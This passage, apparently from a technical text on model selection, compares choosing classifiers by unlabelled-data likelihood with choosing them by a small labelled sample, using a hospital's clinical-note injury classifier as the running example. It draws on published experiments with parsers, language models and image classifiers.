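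A partial swap is harder to find. Suppose a classifier distinguishes ten causes of injury and swaps two rare ones, such as burns and electric shocks. Only labelled notes about burns or shocks would reveal the error, and a random sample of 50 may contain none.

### Explaining the wrong differences

Likelihood can also favour a model whose clusters are unrelated to injuries. Suppose half the notes report an injury, and physicians typed half of the notes and dictated the rest, independently of whether there was an injury. Each note has a score for injury vocabulary and a score for abbreviations. The injury score averages 1 in notes that report an injury and −1 in the others. The abbreviation score averages 3 in typed notes and −3 in dictated ones. Both scores are normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.

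Both candidates are generative classifiers with two clusters. Model A separates the notes by injury vocabulary and describes the abbreviation scores with a single broad normal distribution. Model B instead separates the notes by abbreviation score and uses the single distribution for injury vocabulary.

| Candidate | What its clusters separate | KL divergence per note | Accuracy on injuries |
|---|---|---|---|
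| A | Injury from no injury | 0.46 nats | 84% |
| B | Typed from dictated | 0.01 nats | 50% |

Likelihood selection chooses B, which fits the inputs almost perfectly but classifies injuries no better than chance. A larger sample only makes this choice more certain. Both models are misspecified, because the notes form four clusters and each model has two. The notes differ more by whether they were typed or dictated than by injury, so a model gains more likelihood by describing the difference between typing and dictation.

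Cozman, Cohen and Cirelo, in *Semi-Supervised Learning of Mixture Models and Bayesian Networks*, analysed the same conflict in training. Suppose a generative classifier learns by maximum likelihood from a sample in which a share $\lambda$ of the cases have labels. They proved that as the sample grows, the parameters $\theta$ approach the values that maximise

$$\lambda\,E\big[\log p(x,y\mid\theta)\big]+(1-\lambda)\,E\big[\log p(x\mid\theta)\big].$$

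If the model family contains the true distribution, the same parameters maximise both terms, and unlabelled cases can help only by reducing variance. If it does not, the two terms can have different maxima. Adding unlabelled cases then moves the model from the first maximum towards the second, which may classify worse. With $\lambda=0$, only the second term is left, and likelihood selection ranks candidates by that term.

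Their example has two classes and two measurements. The measurements are independent in the first class but have a correlation of 0.8 in the second, while the model assumes independence in both. The model is given the correct means and variances and estimates only the share of cases in the first class, which is 60%. Labelled data give the right share and an error rate of 7.4%. Unlabelled data give a share of 54.5% and an error rate of 8.1%. The wrong share fits the inputs better because the share is the only parameter that can be adjusted to account for the correlation.

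Cozman and colleagues found the same effect on real data. On a census data set, unlabelled cases improved a naive Bayes classifier trained on 30 labels but worsened one trained on more. They also observed that unlabelled data tended to help in problems with many features and few labels, such as text classification, probably because it reduced variance by more than enough to offset the added bias. This is less encouraging for model selection than for training, because the hospital's candidate models are already trained, so unlabelled data can no longer reduce their variance.

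Liang and Klein studied what models describe instead of the intended labels, using a hidden Markov model for parts of speech, a probabilistic grammar for sentence structure, and a model of which words depend on which. They first estimated each model from hand-annotated Wall Street Journal text, then removed the annotations and continued with expectation–maximisation (EM). EM alternates between guessing the labels and re-estimating the parameters, and never lowers the likelihood of the training text. In all three models, the likelihood rose and the accuracy fell. If the candidates were checkpoints from such a run, selecting by likelihood would tend to keep a late and less accurate one.

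The changes made the analyses more regular. Annotators had tagged modifiers such as "stock-index" sometimes as nouns and sometimes as adjectives, and EM tagged them as adjectives more often. A hidden state that had contained only the symbol "#" filled up with proper nouns such as "Oct." and "Chapter", which also come before numbers. In the dependency model, the variance in the number of words attached to a noun fell from 1.38 to 0.41, because attaching one word at a time gave a higher likelihood than attaching several to the same noun.

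Liang and Klein also generated artificial text from a fitted hidden Markov model, so the model family was correct. With 500,000 sentences, EM raised likelihood and accuracy together, even from a nearly uniform start, and accuracy reached about 90%. This is evidence that accuracy fell on real text because the model was misspecified, rather than because of a fault in EM.

The hospital can check for this problem by comparing the likeliest candidate's predictions with what it already knows about each note, such as its author, ward, length and format. In the example, B's predictions would almost exactly match the division between typed and dictated notes. A small labelled sample would also show the problem, because model A's 34-point lead over B is almost four standard errors on 50 notes. Cozman and colleagues suggest monitoring classification error as unlabelled data are added during training,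 and treating a significant rise as a sign that the model's assumptions are wrong.

### High likelihoods for simple inputs

A model can give a higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to inputs like those in its training data. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) using Glow, an image model that can compute exact likelihoods. They reported likelihood in bits per dimension, which is comparable to bits per byte for text. A lower number means a higher likelihood.

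| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN (house numbers) | 2.389 |
| SVHN | SVHN | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.833 |
| MNIST | MNIST | 1.262 |

The model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle pictures, gave pictures of house numbers a higher likelihood than new pictures of animals and vehicles. The same thing happened with two other types of generative model, and averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models did not prevent it. Images of a single colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 bits per dimension for the CIFAR-10 model (fewer bits mean a higher likelihood).

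These results count less against likelihood selection than they seem to, because likelihood selection compares different models on the same inputs. The model trained on house numbers beat the CIFAR-10 model on house numbers, and the model trained on handwritten digits beat the clothing model on digits. It would be a mistake, though, to treat one model's high likelihood on the target as evidence that the target resembles the model's training data. If a classifier trained on newspapers predicts clinical notes better than it predicts newspapers, the notes may just be more repetitive.

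Nalisnick and colleagues explained the results by the spread of the data. If a normal model has mean 0 and variance $s^2$, and the inputs have mean 0 and variance $v$, the average log-density is

$$-\tfrac12\ln(2\pi s^2)-\frac{v}{2s^2}.$$

This increases as $v$ falls, so inputs clustered closely around the model's mean have higher likelihood than its own training data. SVHN has roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance in all three colour channels. For a restricted version of Glow, an approximate calculation predicted that SVHN would have the higher likelihood whatever the model's trained parameter values. Reducing the contrast of the images also raised their likelihood, as this explanation predicts.

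A related explanation distinguishes typical outcomes from the most probable ones. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, with a log-probability of −51, while any particular sequence with 60 heads has −67. But there are so many sequences with about 60 heads that one of them almost always occurs. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether inputs have likelihoods typical of the model, so an unusually high likelihood is also a warning. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases.

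Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, gave a more general account based on the complexity of the input. They measured complexity by the size of an image after lossless compression. Across 12 data sets, the correlation between compressed size and log-likelihood was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. They also simplified images of random noise in steps, and the likelihood rose at each step.

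To correct for complexity, they subtracted the compressed size $L(x)$ from the negative log-likelihood, with both in bits per dimension:

$$S(x)=-\log_2 p(x)-L(x).$$

A high $S$ suggests that the input is unfamiliar. For a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, using $S$ instead of likelihood alone raised the chance that a random house-number image was scored as less familiar than a random CIFAR-10 image from 8% to 95%. The correction helped much less when the data sets were similar. With another model, PixelCNN++, the same chance for images from CIFAR-100, which contains other everyday objects, rose only from 53% to 54%.

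The correction cannot change which candidate the hospital selects, because the compressed size of a note is the same for all of them. But it can show that every candidate models the notes poorly, which is the case if an ordinary compression program encodes them in fewer bits than the likeliest candidate does. Passing this check is only weak evidence that a candidate models the notes well, since a good language model should easily beat such a program.

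The underlying problem persists in newer work. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) reports that it is especially strong when the training data are more complex than the new inputs. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) corrects the likelihood ranking by perturbing each input before scoring it, with stronger perturbations for inputs that are less similar to stored examples of familiar data.

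Repeated text can also affect the ranking of candidates. Suppose each note contains 50 tokens of clinical text and a standard privacy notice of 200 tokens. Candidate A predicts the notice better by 0.1 nats per token, perhaps because similar notices were in its training data. Candidate B predicts the clinical text better by 0.2 nats per token. A gains 20 nats on the notice and loses 10 on the clinical text, so likelihood selects A. The hospital can check whether repeated text decided the ranking by removing the repeated passages and seeing if the top candidate changes.

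### Confidence mixed with correctness

The perplexity of correct outputs depends on confidence as well as accuracy. This problem concerns $p(y\mid x)$, not the input likelihood, so even with labels the hospital can still choose a less accurate classifier if it ranks classifiers by log-loss (the average negative log-probability of the correct label) instead of accuracy.

Suppose classifier A is right 80% of the time and always has 95% confidence, while classifier B is right 75% of the time and always has 75% confidence. Their log-losses are 0.64 and 0.56, so choosing the model with the lower log-loss would select B, although A is more accurate.

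Veličković and colleagues calculated how much accuracy a model needs to justify its confidence. A model with constant confidence $c$ has log-loss $\ell$ when its accuracy is

$$a=\frac{\ell+\ln(1-c)}{\ln(1-c)-\ln c}.$$

Plotting $a$ against $c$ for a fixed $\ell$ gives an iso-perplexity curve, along which all models have the same loss. A model below the curve loses to the reference model even if it is more accurate. To match classifier B, a more confident model needs these accuracies:

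| Confidence | Accuracy needed to match B |
|---|---|
| 75% | 75.0% |
| 90% | 79.2% |
| 95% | 82.6% |
| 99% | 88.0% |
| 99.9% | 91.9% |

As confidence approaches 100%, so does the accuracy needed. The curves can also slope downwards, in which case a model can become less accurate and still improve its loss. For example, a model with 80% accuracy and 60% confidence has a loss of 0.59. A model with 74% accuracy and 80% confidence has a slightly lower loss and would be selected.

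A real model's confidence varies from case to case, so Veličković and colleagues also tested how loss and accuracy were related during training. They trained a Transformer, the neural network design behind most language models, on the parity task, which is to determine whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits, saved a checkpoint every 100 steps for 5,000 steps, and tested each checkpoint on new strings of the same lengths and on strings of 128 bits.

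On the familiar lengths, log-perplexity and the F1 score (a measure of correct predictions) had a correlation of −0.94, so a lower loss reliably meant a better model. On the 128-bit strings, the correlation was positive. The checkpoint with the best F1 score on these strings had one of the worst losses and was among the most confident. A close relation between loss and accuracy in the source domain may therefore not hold in the target domain, though a result from one model on an artificial task doesn't show how often the order reverses in practice.

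The hospital can check for this problem by ranking its classifiers by accuracy and by log-loss on the same 50 labelled notes. Where the rankings differ, it can compare each classifier's average confidence with its accuracy. If the goal is correct labels, it should choose by accuracy. Adjusting each classifier's confidence to match its accuracy would also remove the problem in this example, because A's loss would fall to 0.50. But estimating the adjustment also requires labels, and an estimate from only 50 would be rough.

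### A wrong answer with almost no loss

Veličković and colleagues also proved that a language model can give a wrong answer with almost no increase in perplexity. Their theorem covers a copying task, in which the model reads a string of bits and must reproduce it. The model is a decoder-only Transformer, which reads and writes from left to right, and it always outputs the bit to which it assigns the higher probability. The proof also requires the model's representation of token positions to stay bounded, as it does under most common methods of encoding position.

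The theorem applies when the model can confidently copy every initial part of some infinite string. For every sufficiently long part, the model copies some other string of the same length wrongly, with almost the same log-perplexity. If the model is completely confident on the original string, the log-perplexity of the failed copy approaches zero as the strings get longer.

The proof changes one bit of the original string. In a very long input, one bit hardly affects the model's output probabilities, so the model reproduces the original string instead of the changed one. It gets only one bit wrong, which adds little to the average loss per bit. If the model gave the correct bit a probability of 0.001, the error would add 6.9 nats to the total loss, but over 1,000 bits it would raise the average by only 0.007.

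Veličković and colleagues observed this pattern in a small copying model and, with more noise, in Gemma 3 4B, a general language model. They compared strings of zeros with strings of zeros ending in a one. As the strings grew longer, the probability of copying the final one correctly collapsed, while the perplexities of the two kinds of string converged.

The theorem proves that such failures exist but does not show how common they are or whether perplexity will rank two particular models wrongly. It also matters little for a classifier that outputs one label per note, because there is no long output over which to average the error. It matters more for tasks such as copying a patient's medication list, where one wrong digit in a dose can be dangerous. For such tasks, the hospital should count the outputs that are entirely correct.

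### Averages over uninformative tokens

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, had earlier argued that perplexity fails to predict how well models use long texts because it averages over the wrong tokens, not because log-probability itself is at fault. *Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (2024) had found that LLaMA2, which can handle only 4,096 tokens at once, had a perplexity comparable to that of models built for much longer texts.

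Most tokens are easy to predict from the few sentences before them, so a model can achieve a low average perplexity without using the rest of the document. Fang and colleagues tested this on LongEval, where a model must find a number in a long list. Perplexity on the number's tokens correlated closely with accuracy, but perplexity on the rest of the answer was almost unrelated to it.

Ordinary documents do not come with the important tokens marked. Their remedy, LongPPL, finds them with a strong reference model $p_0$:

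1. Compute the log-probability of each token given the full preceding text.
2. Compute it again given only a short stretch of preceding text, about 4,096 tokens in their main experiment.
3. Keep the token if the full text raises its log-probability by more than 2 and the log-probability with the full text is above −2.
4. Compute each candidate's perplexity on the selected tokens only.

The first condition in step 3 selects tokens that become at least 7.4 times as probable with the full text. The second excludes tokens that remain hard to predict. On LongEval, where the answer tokens are known, the two conditions together identified them with 98.2% accuracy.

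Fang and colleagues then calculated both measures on 50 government reports and correlated each with the models' scores on three tests of long-text ability. Lower perplexity should go with higher scores, so a good measure has a correlation near −1.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| LongPPL | −0.97 | −0.85 | −0.83 |

Later work supports the basic finding. *Cracks in the Foundation* (Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues, 2026) trained 26 models of similar size and slightly different design on the same data. After further training on long texts, the models' scores on HELMET, another test of long-text ability, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Perplexity on 11 kinds of held-out text, measured before that further training, explained at most 39% of the variance in these scores. LongPPL, calculated on the finished models, agreed closely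 with HELMET and RULER.

Perplexity can favour the model that is worse on the important tokens, because there are so few of them. In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026), tokens that depended on distant text made up 1.42% of all tokens in 10,000 government reports. If model A is better by 0.5 nats on each of these tokens and model B is better by 0.01 nats on each of the others, B has the lower perplexity overall. However, measuring only so few tokens gives noisy results. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) excludes texts with fewer than 10 selected tokens because their LongPPL sometimes rose to extreme values.

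Veličković and colleagues accept that averaging is part of the problem, and their theorem about copying supports this. They note that LongPPL might not have this weakness, because it averages over far fewer tokens. But they argue that log-probability is also a problem because it can favour a less accurate model even when there is only one output and nothing to average. The example of classifiers A and B shows why choosing better tokens would not solve this second problem.

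LongPPL is also specific to long texts. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026), which compares ways for a model to write out its reasoning, reports rank correlations of 0.60 and 0.62 for LongPPL, against 0.82 for ordinary perplexity. The texts were short, so distant context had little to add. Most of the hospital's notes are short too. The hospital would need another way to find the tokens that matter for recognising injuries, because comparing long with short context would not identify them. It could score only sentences containing words such as "fell" or "fracture", but it would then need labelled notes to check whether this ranking follows accuracy better than the original one.

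## Experiments that applied both criteria to the same candidates

The hospital would learn most from an experiment that ranks the same candidates by both criteria when the researchers know every candidate's true accuracy. Smith and Eisner ran such an experiment with parsers. *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?* (Zeng, Hui and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar one with language models, and *AgentSSL* (Lin, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports one with image classifiers. Only the parsing experiment used likelihood on target inputs, and none of the three was designed to test distribution shift.

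| Experiment | Candidates | Label-free score | Likelihood on target inputs? | Distribution shift? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith and Eisner | 18 parsers per language | Probability of unannotated sentences | Yes | No |
| Zeng and colleagues | 50 language models | Perplexity on general text | No, the text came from elsewhere | Not by design |
| Lin and colleagues | 16,977 trained programs | Measures of clustering and prediction | No | None described, but label shift is possible |

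### Eighteen parsers in six languages

Smith and Eisner wanted a parser to learn grammar from unannotated text. Their parser attaches each word to the word it depends on, such as an adjective to its noun. Its input is part-of-speech tags, not words. For each of six languages, they trained it with EM on between 1,676 and 8,227 sentences of at most ten words, from three starting points and with six amounts of smoothing.

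Both criteria used the same set of about 500 development sentences, but only supervised selection used their human annotations. The table gives the accuracy of each choice on about 500 test sentences, measured by an F-measure that is roughly the percentage of words attached correctly.

| Language | Oracle | Supervised selection | Likelihood selection | Worst candidate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 54.4 | 54.4 | 19.8 | 19.8 |
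| Mandarin | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.2 | 31.8 |
| Turkish | 51.4 | 48.0 | 41.2 | 32.1 |
| Portuguese | 43.0 | 42.3 | 37.4 | 35.4 |
| Bulgarian | 45.6 | 45.6 | 44.6 | 24.7 |
| English | 42.0 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 21.8 |
| Unweighted mean | 47.7 | 47.0 | 37.0 | 27.6 |

The average regret was 10.8 points for likelihood selection and 0.8 points for supervised selection. German accounts for more than half of the total regret for likelihood selection, because the parser selected by likelihood for German was the worst of the 18. Without German, the averages are 6.0 and 0.9 points. Likelihood selection did as well as supervised selection only on English.

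Distribution shift cannot explain this result, because the training, development and test sentences for each language came from the same collection. All the parsers also learned by maximising a smoothed likelihood, so the selection score matched their training objective. The most likely remaining explanation is that the parser was misspecified. For example, it cannot use information about individual words, which makes many Mandarin noun compounds nearly impossible to analyse. Liang and Klein's later experiments support this explanation, because EM lowered accuracy on real text but not on text generated by a correctly specified model.

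Smith (2006), in *Novel Estimation Methods for Unsupervised Discovery of Latent Structure in Natural Language Text*, adds a baseline that attaches every word to the next one. It scored 47.0 on German, 42.9 on Mandarin and 61.8 on Turkish, beating the parser that likelihood selected for each language. On Turkish, it also beat the oracle's choice, the best of the 18 parsers, by 10 points.

Smith also scored the parsers on undirected accuracy, which counts a link as correct even if it runs the wrong way, such as a noun attached to its adjective. Supervised selection's average lead fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 on this measure, and its lead for German fell from 34.6 to 16.7. Much of the lead therefore came from the likelihood-selected parsers linking the right words in the wrong direction, an error similar to swapping labels. But those parsers had not necessarily learned much about which words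 belong together, because just linking neighbouring words gives an undirected accuracy between 55 and 69.

### Adding more candidates

To see whether a larger pool would help, Smith drew 100 random starting points for the English parser and ran EM from each, without smoothing. The correlation between the log-likelihood of the training text and test accuracy was 0.12 before EM and 0.40 after it, so likelihood then explained about 16% of the variance in accuracy.

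The best of the three hand-designed starting points produced a parser with about 42% accuracy. With 39 random starts, supervised selection, which used labels, found one with 63.4% accuracy. Likelihood selection chose a much less accurate parser, and its choices did not consistently improve as Smith added more starts.

Zero probabilities can also make it impossible to select a model by likelihood. Smith compared three unsmoothed parsers per language, one from each hand-designed starting point. In German and Bulgarian, all three gave the development text a log-likelihood of minus infinity, so likelihood could not rank them. Supervised selection, which used annotations, picked the best of the three in both languages.

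In English, likelihood did rank the parsers, but the top-ranked parser on the development text had an accuracy of 22.7%, while another had 41.6%. The more accurate parser had the highest likelihood on the training text. It probably ranked lower on the development text because it gave a very low or zero probability to a few tag sequences that were rare or absent in the training text. Smoothing would have reduced this problem, and choosing by likelihood among the smoothed English parsers gave one with an accuracy of 41.6%.

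### Selecting with the labels or training on them

Smith reduced the development set used for supervised selection from 500 annotated sentences to as few as about 10. With few exceptions, the accuracy of the selected parsers changed little. This held for parsers trained with EM and with three newer methods.

Ten labelled notes would probably be less informative for the hospital than ten labelled sentences were for choosing a parser. The parsers differed greatly in accuracy, so the good ones were easy to find. Each sentence also contains several links. At the Turkish average of 5.3 words per sentence, 50 sentences contain about 215 links, while 50 notes give the hospital only 50 results. Suppose two candidates are 10 points apart and disagree on 40% of cases. If the cases were independent, the better candidate would come out ahead 99% of the time with 215 results and 87% of the time with 50.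 Links in the same sentence are not independent, so the true advantage of sentences over notes is smaller.

Smith also trained a parser directly on the annotated sentences. With all 500, this consistently worked better than using them to choose among parsers trained without annotations. One reason is that choosing one of 18 candidates can use at most $\log_2 18\approx4.2$ bits of information from the annotations, however many there are. Training can use every link to adjust the parser's probabilities (2,765 in the English version).

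Training on annotations alone had a smaller advantage when there were few annotations. With up to 50 annotated sentences, a method that learned from both the annotated and the unannotated text performed best.

These results concern parsers trained without any annotations. The hospital's classifiers were already trained on thousands of labelled newspaper articles, so training on another 50 examples would improve them much less. Still, if the hospital can retrain its classifiers, it should consider whether some of the 50 notes would be more useful for training.

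### Fifty language models before fine-tuning

Zeng and colleagues studied how to predict which language model will be best after fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Developers want to predict this because fine-tuning is expensive. The researchers continued the training of a one-billion-parameter model in 50 different ways, using up to 100 billion tokens. The versions differed in training objective, mixture of texts, learning rate, or the filtering and tagging of documents.

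They then fine-tuned every version on three groups of tasks: commonsense reasoning, answering questions using a retrieved document, and answering questions from memory. For each of the 1,225 possible pairs, they checked whether a score measured before fine-tuning correctly predicted which model would be better afterwards, which random guessing would get right half the time.

Two of the scores need no labels. They are ordinary left-to-right perplexity and perplexity on short stretches of hidden text that the model must fill in. The other scores are few-shot accuracies, meaning the share of questions a model answers correctly when the prompt contains one to five worked examples.

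| Score before fine-tuning | Commonsense reasoning | Questions with a document | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right perplexity | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Perplexity on hidden stretches | 70% | 62% | 61% |
| Few-shot accuracy, commonsense | 57% | 57% | 53% |
| Few-shot accuracy, with a document | 70% | 77% | 70% |
| Few-shot accuracy, from memory | 44% | 45% | 47% |

Left-to-right perplexity was wrong for about two-thirds of the model pairs, and it did worse as the difference between the two models grew. The best few-shot score was close to chance for the 20% of pairs with the smallest differences and right about 90% of the time for the 20% with the largest.

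The published scores of the individual models allow a rough calculation of regret. On commonsense reasoning after fine-tuning, the best model reached about 75% and the average was about 72%. The three models tied for the lowest perplexity reached only about 70%, which is worse than choosing at random would do on average. Few-shot accuracy on questions with a document would have selected a model that reached about 73%. The regret was therefore about 5 points for perplexity and 2 for few-shot accuracy.

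The experiment by Zeng and colleagues is a weaker test of likelihood selection than the parsing experiment. They measured perplexity on the Pile, a large and varied collection of text, rather than on the questions the models would later answer. A model trained mostly on web pages may predict the Pile's other kinds of text badly without being worse at commonsense reasoning. Fine-tuning on the task also changed all the candidates between scoring and use, whereas the hospital will use its classifiers as they are.

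Zeng and colleagues computed the few-shot results on whole test sets, so these results don't test small labelled samples either. Whole test sets leave much less sampling noise than 50 labels would, and the errors must mostly come from the difference between answering a few-shot prompt and performing well after fine-tuning. For example, few-shot accuracy on questions answered from memory picked the wrong model more often than the right one, even for performance on those same questions after fine-tuning.

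Perplexity may still be informative when candidates differ in size. Zeng and colleagues cite several studies in which larger models had both lower perplexity and better results after fine-tuning. Their own 50 models were all the same size, so this relation could not help in choosing among them.

### When the training objective and the selection score differ

A model trained to fill in hidden stretches of text may be bad at predicting text from left to right but still good at other tasks. Ranking it by left-to-right perplexity would penalise it for its training objective. Only 15 of the 50 models were trained solely on left-to-right prediction, so this mismatch could explain much of perplexity's poor performance as a ranking criterion.

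The clearest evidence comes from the five models trained only to fill in hidden stretches of text, which differed in learning rate. Their ranking by left-to-right perplexity, from best to worst, was exactly the reverse of their ranking by commonsense accuracy after fine-tuning. As perplexity rose from 2.6 to 3.3, accuracy rose from about 70% to 75%.

The same mismatch may make the other label-free score look better than it is. For half of the 50 models, the additional training used filling in hidden stretches as an objective, either alone or with another. All 25 of these models had a perplexity of 8.0 or less on the hidden stretches, while the other 25 had 9.0 or more. The score therefore largely reflects whether a model was trained on this task. That training tended to help after fine-tuning in this pool, but the score could be much less useful for comparing models that all had the same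 objective.

Perplexity can also fail without a mismatch. Six models were trained only on left-to-right prediction and differed only in their mixture of training texts. The model with lower perplexity was better at commonsense reasoning in 5 of 15 pairs, no better a rate than in the full pool. In another group of five, which differed only in learning rate, the model with the lowest perplexity came last after fine-tuning. These groups are small and most differences within them were under 2 points, so they don't show how often perplexity fails without a mismatch.

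Smith's parsers provide a more controlled comparison. Besides the 18 candidates trained with EM, Smith and Eisner trained parsers with two methods that do not simply maximise likelihood.

Contrastive estimation trains the parser to give a real sentence a higher probability than slightly damaged copies of it, such as copies with a word missing. The label-free criterion was the same contrastive score used in training, computed on the development sentences. This score measures a sentence's probability only relative to its damaged copies, so it is not an input likelihood.

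In structural annealing, the parser first learns with a strong preference for links between nearby words. The training objective multiplies the probability of each tree by $e^{\delta L}$, where $L$ is the total length of its links. A negative $\delta$ penalises long links, and training gradually raises $\delta$, often past zero. The label-free criterion was the likelihood under the original model, in which $\delta=0$, so it did not match the objective of any parser that stopped at another value, such as the best German parser, which stopped at $\delta=0.5$.

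The table gives the average accuracy over the six languages. The contrastive estimation results are for the version that made damaged copies by deleting a word or swapping two words.

| Training method | Label-free score | Selected without labels | Selected with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM | Likelihood, matching the training | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| Contrastive estimation | Contrastive score, matching the training | 44.1 | 55.4 |
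| Structural annealing | Likelihood, not matching the training | 39.1 | 61.3 |

Labels had an advantage of 10 to 11 points where the label-free score matched the training and 22 points where it did not. Smith attributes the poor label-free results with structural annealing to this mismatch. However, the annealing pool also included parsers from different starting values and stopping points, which gave the label-free criterion more opportunities to choose badly and may explain part of the increase. The EM pool had no mismatch, and labels still had a 10-point advantage there.

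The hospital should therefore list the objective each candidate was trained on before using likelihood. If the objectives differ, it can rank the candidates by likelihood within each objective, then use labels to compare the top candidates from each group. Ranking the whole pool by likelihood may mainly separate the candidates by training method.

### Choosing among thousands of programs

Lin and colleagues tested selection on a much larger pool. They had an AI agent write and revise programs that learn to classify images from a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. The six data sets covered textures, scenes, satellite images, eye disease, object counts and road scenes, each tested with two numbers of labels. Under oracle selection, which uses the test labels to pick the best program, the agent's programs beat the best human-designed method in 8 of 12 settings, by up to 21.8 points,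 but someone without those labels would still have to find the best program.

The agent received one of two kinds of feedback. The first, noisy validation, was accuracy on a held-out part of the small labelled set, with cross-validation on most data sets. The second was the average of eight label-free measures, such as how clearly the images formed clusters. None of these measures is an input likelihood, because the classifiers do not model the probability of an image. The table gives the regret, in percentage points, from keeping the program with the best feedback score.

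| Data set | Labels per class | Noisy validation | Label-free average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTD (textures) | 3 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| DTD | 6 | 2.3 | 10.7 |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 3 | 0.1 | 1.9 |
| SUN397 | 6 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| RESISC45 (satellite images) | 1 | Not possible | 14.4 |
| RESISC45 | 2 | 10.4 | 2.3 |
| Retinopathy (eye disease) | 40 | 38.1 | 24.1 |
| Retinopathy | 80 | 47.3 | 18.6 |
| CLEVR (object counts) | 10 | 0.0 | 13.6 |
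| CLEVR | 20 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| KITTI (road scenes) | 5 | 8.2 | 10.5 |
| KITTI | 10 | 19.8 | 21.0 |

Noisy validation had the lower regret in 8 of the 11 settings where both criteria could be applied, but its average regret was slightly higher, at 11.8 points against 10.3, because it did very poorly on Retinopathy. Without that data set, its average was 4.9 points against 7.8.

These figures do not compare the two criteria on the same candidates, because the agent wrote different programs in response to each kind of feedback. The agent had also been trying to raise the score later used to select the winner, so some high scores may reflect chance, as with any repeated use of one validation sample. The problem also arose with human-designed methods, where selecting by a combined ranking on label-free measures gave a regret of up to 42.7 points.

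The Retinopathy result is surprising because this data set had the most labels per class. Label shift may explain it. The labelled images were balanced across the classes, which are stages of the disease. If healthy eyes are more common among the test images, as they are in most screening programmes, accuracy on a balanced sample can favour the wrong program. Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would fit their finding that feedback scores, including noisy validation, could be negatively correlated with test accuracy on this data set. The hospital would create the same problem if it validated its classifiers on equal numbers of notes with and without an injury when only 5% of its notes report one.

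### Comparing criteria on the same programs

To separate program selection from program writing, Lin and colleagues released *ProgramSelectBench*, a benchmark with the stored predictions of all 16,977 trained programs. It groups the programs into 35 pools by data set, number of labels and how they were produced, so that every criterion can rank the same candidates.

Label-free measures were unreliable on these pools. They did badly on most of the Retinopathy and KITTI pools, and the same measure could succeed on one pool and fail on another from the same data set. Three clustering measures had regrets of 0 and 3 points on the CLEVR programs written with noisy validation, but 15 and 39 points on those written with label-free feedback. The label-free feedback included these three measures, which probably explains the difference. The agent had already been raising them, so a high value was no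 longer good evidence of an accurate program.

The five criteria that used up to 25 labels from the test images had much lower regret. Four were active methods, which choose the images to label. The fifth used randomly chosen images, which is how the hospital would carry out supervised selection. Random labelling did very well, and it had the lowest average regret of any criterion on the pools of human-designed methods.

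The programs in many of these pools differed widely in accuracy, so even 25 labels could exclude the worst. The outcome still depended on which images were labelled. With random labelling, the standard deviation of the final regret over repeated draws averaged 3.8 points.

These labels also came from the images used to judge the programs. On Retinopathy, noisy validation used labels from the balanced training set, which were also needed for training. The small target sample contained fewer labels but avoided both problems.

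### When selection was the better use of labels

Lin and colleagues also compared two ways to divide a fixed number of labels. The first used all of them for training and selected a program with a label-free measure. The second used half for training and half for selection. The table shows how many points of accuracy the second gained or lost relative to the first, with random labelling and across all five ways of choosing which images to label.

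| Data set | Random labelling | Range over five methods |
|---|---|---|
| DTD | −4.7 | −4.7 to −1.9 |
| SUN397 | −0.8 | −2.1 to −0.8 |
| RESISC45 | −3.5 | −13.2 to −0.9 |
| Retinopathy | +26.1 | +18.7 to +26.1 |
| CLEVR | −5.8 | −29.1 to −2.1 |
| KITTI | +10.0 | 0.0 to +14.6 |

On four data sets, training on all the labels was slightly better. On the other two, where label-free measures worked badly, saving labels for model selection usually brought large gains. With random labelling, saving labels gained 3.6 points on average, but the median was a loss of about 2 points.

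The comparison changes both the number of training labels and the selection criterion at once. It does not include training on half the labels and selecting without labels, which would show how much of each difference came from having fewer training examples. It also leaves out training on all the labels and selecting by cross-validation.

These results are compatible with Smith's finding that 500 annotated sentences were more useful for training than for selection. Training on the annotations produced a better parser than any in the pool was likely to be, so it mattered little which of them was selected. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, the programs were trained on labels under both options, and on Retinopathy and KITTI the label-free choice was often so poor that a few extra training labels could not make up for it.

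If the hospital cannot retrain its classifiers, using the 50 labels for selection takes nothing away from training. If it can, the reason to keep some labels for selection is strongest when the candidates disagree on many notes, because the best and worst may then differ widely in accuracy.

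## Label-free scores for classifiers that have no input likelihood

If the hospital's classifiers are encoders with no input likelihood, the hospital can still compare their predictions on the 20,000 unlabelled notes. We write $p_k(c\mid x_j)$ for the probability that candidate $k$ gives to class $c$ on note $j$.

Suppose half the notes report an injury. Classifier A labels 90% of each kind of note correctly, always with 90% confidence. Classifier B answers "no injury" to every note with 99.9% confidence. Classifier C is a copy of A with its labels swapped. Three common label-free scores rate them as follows:

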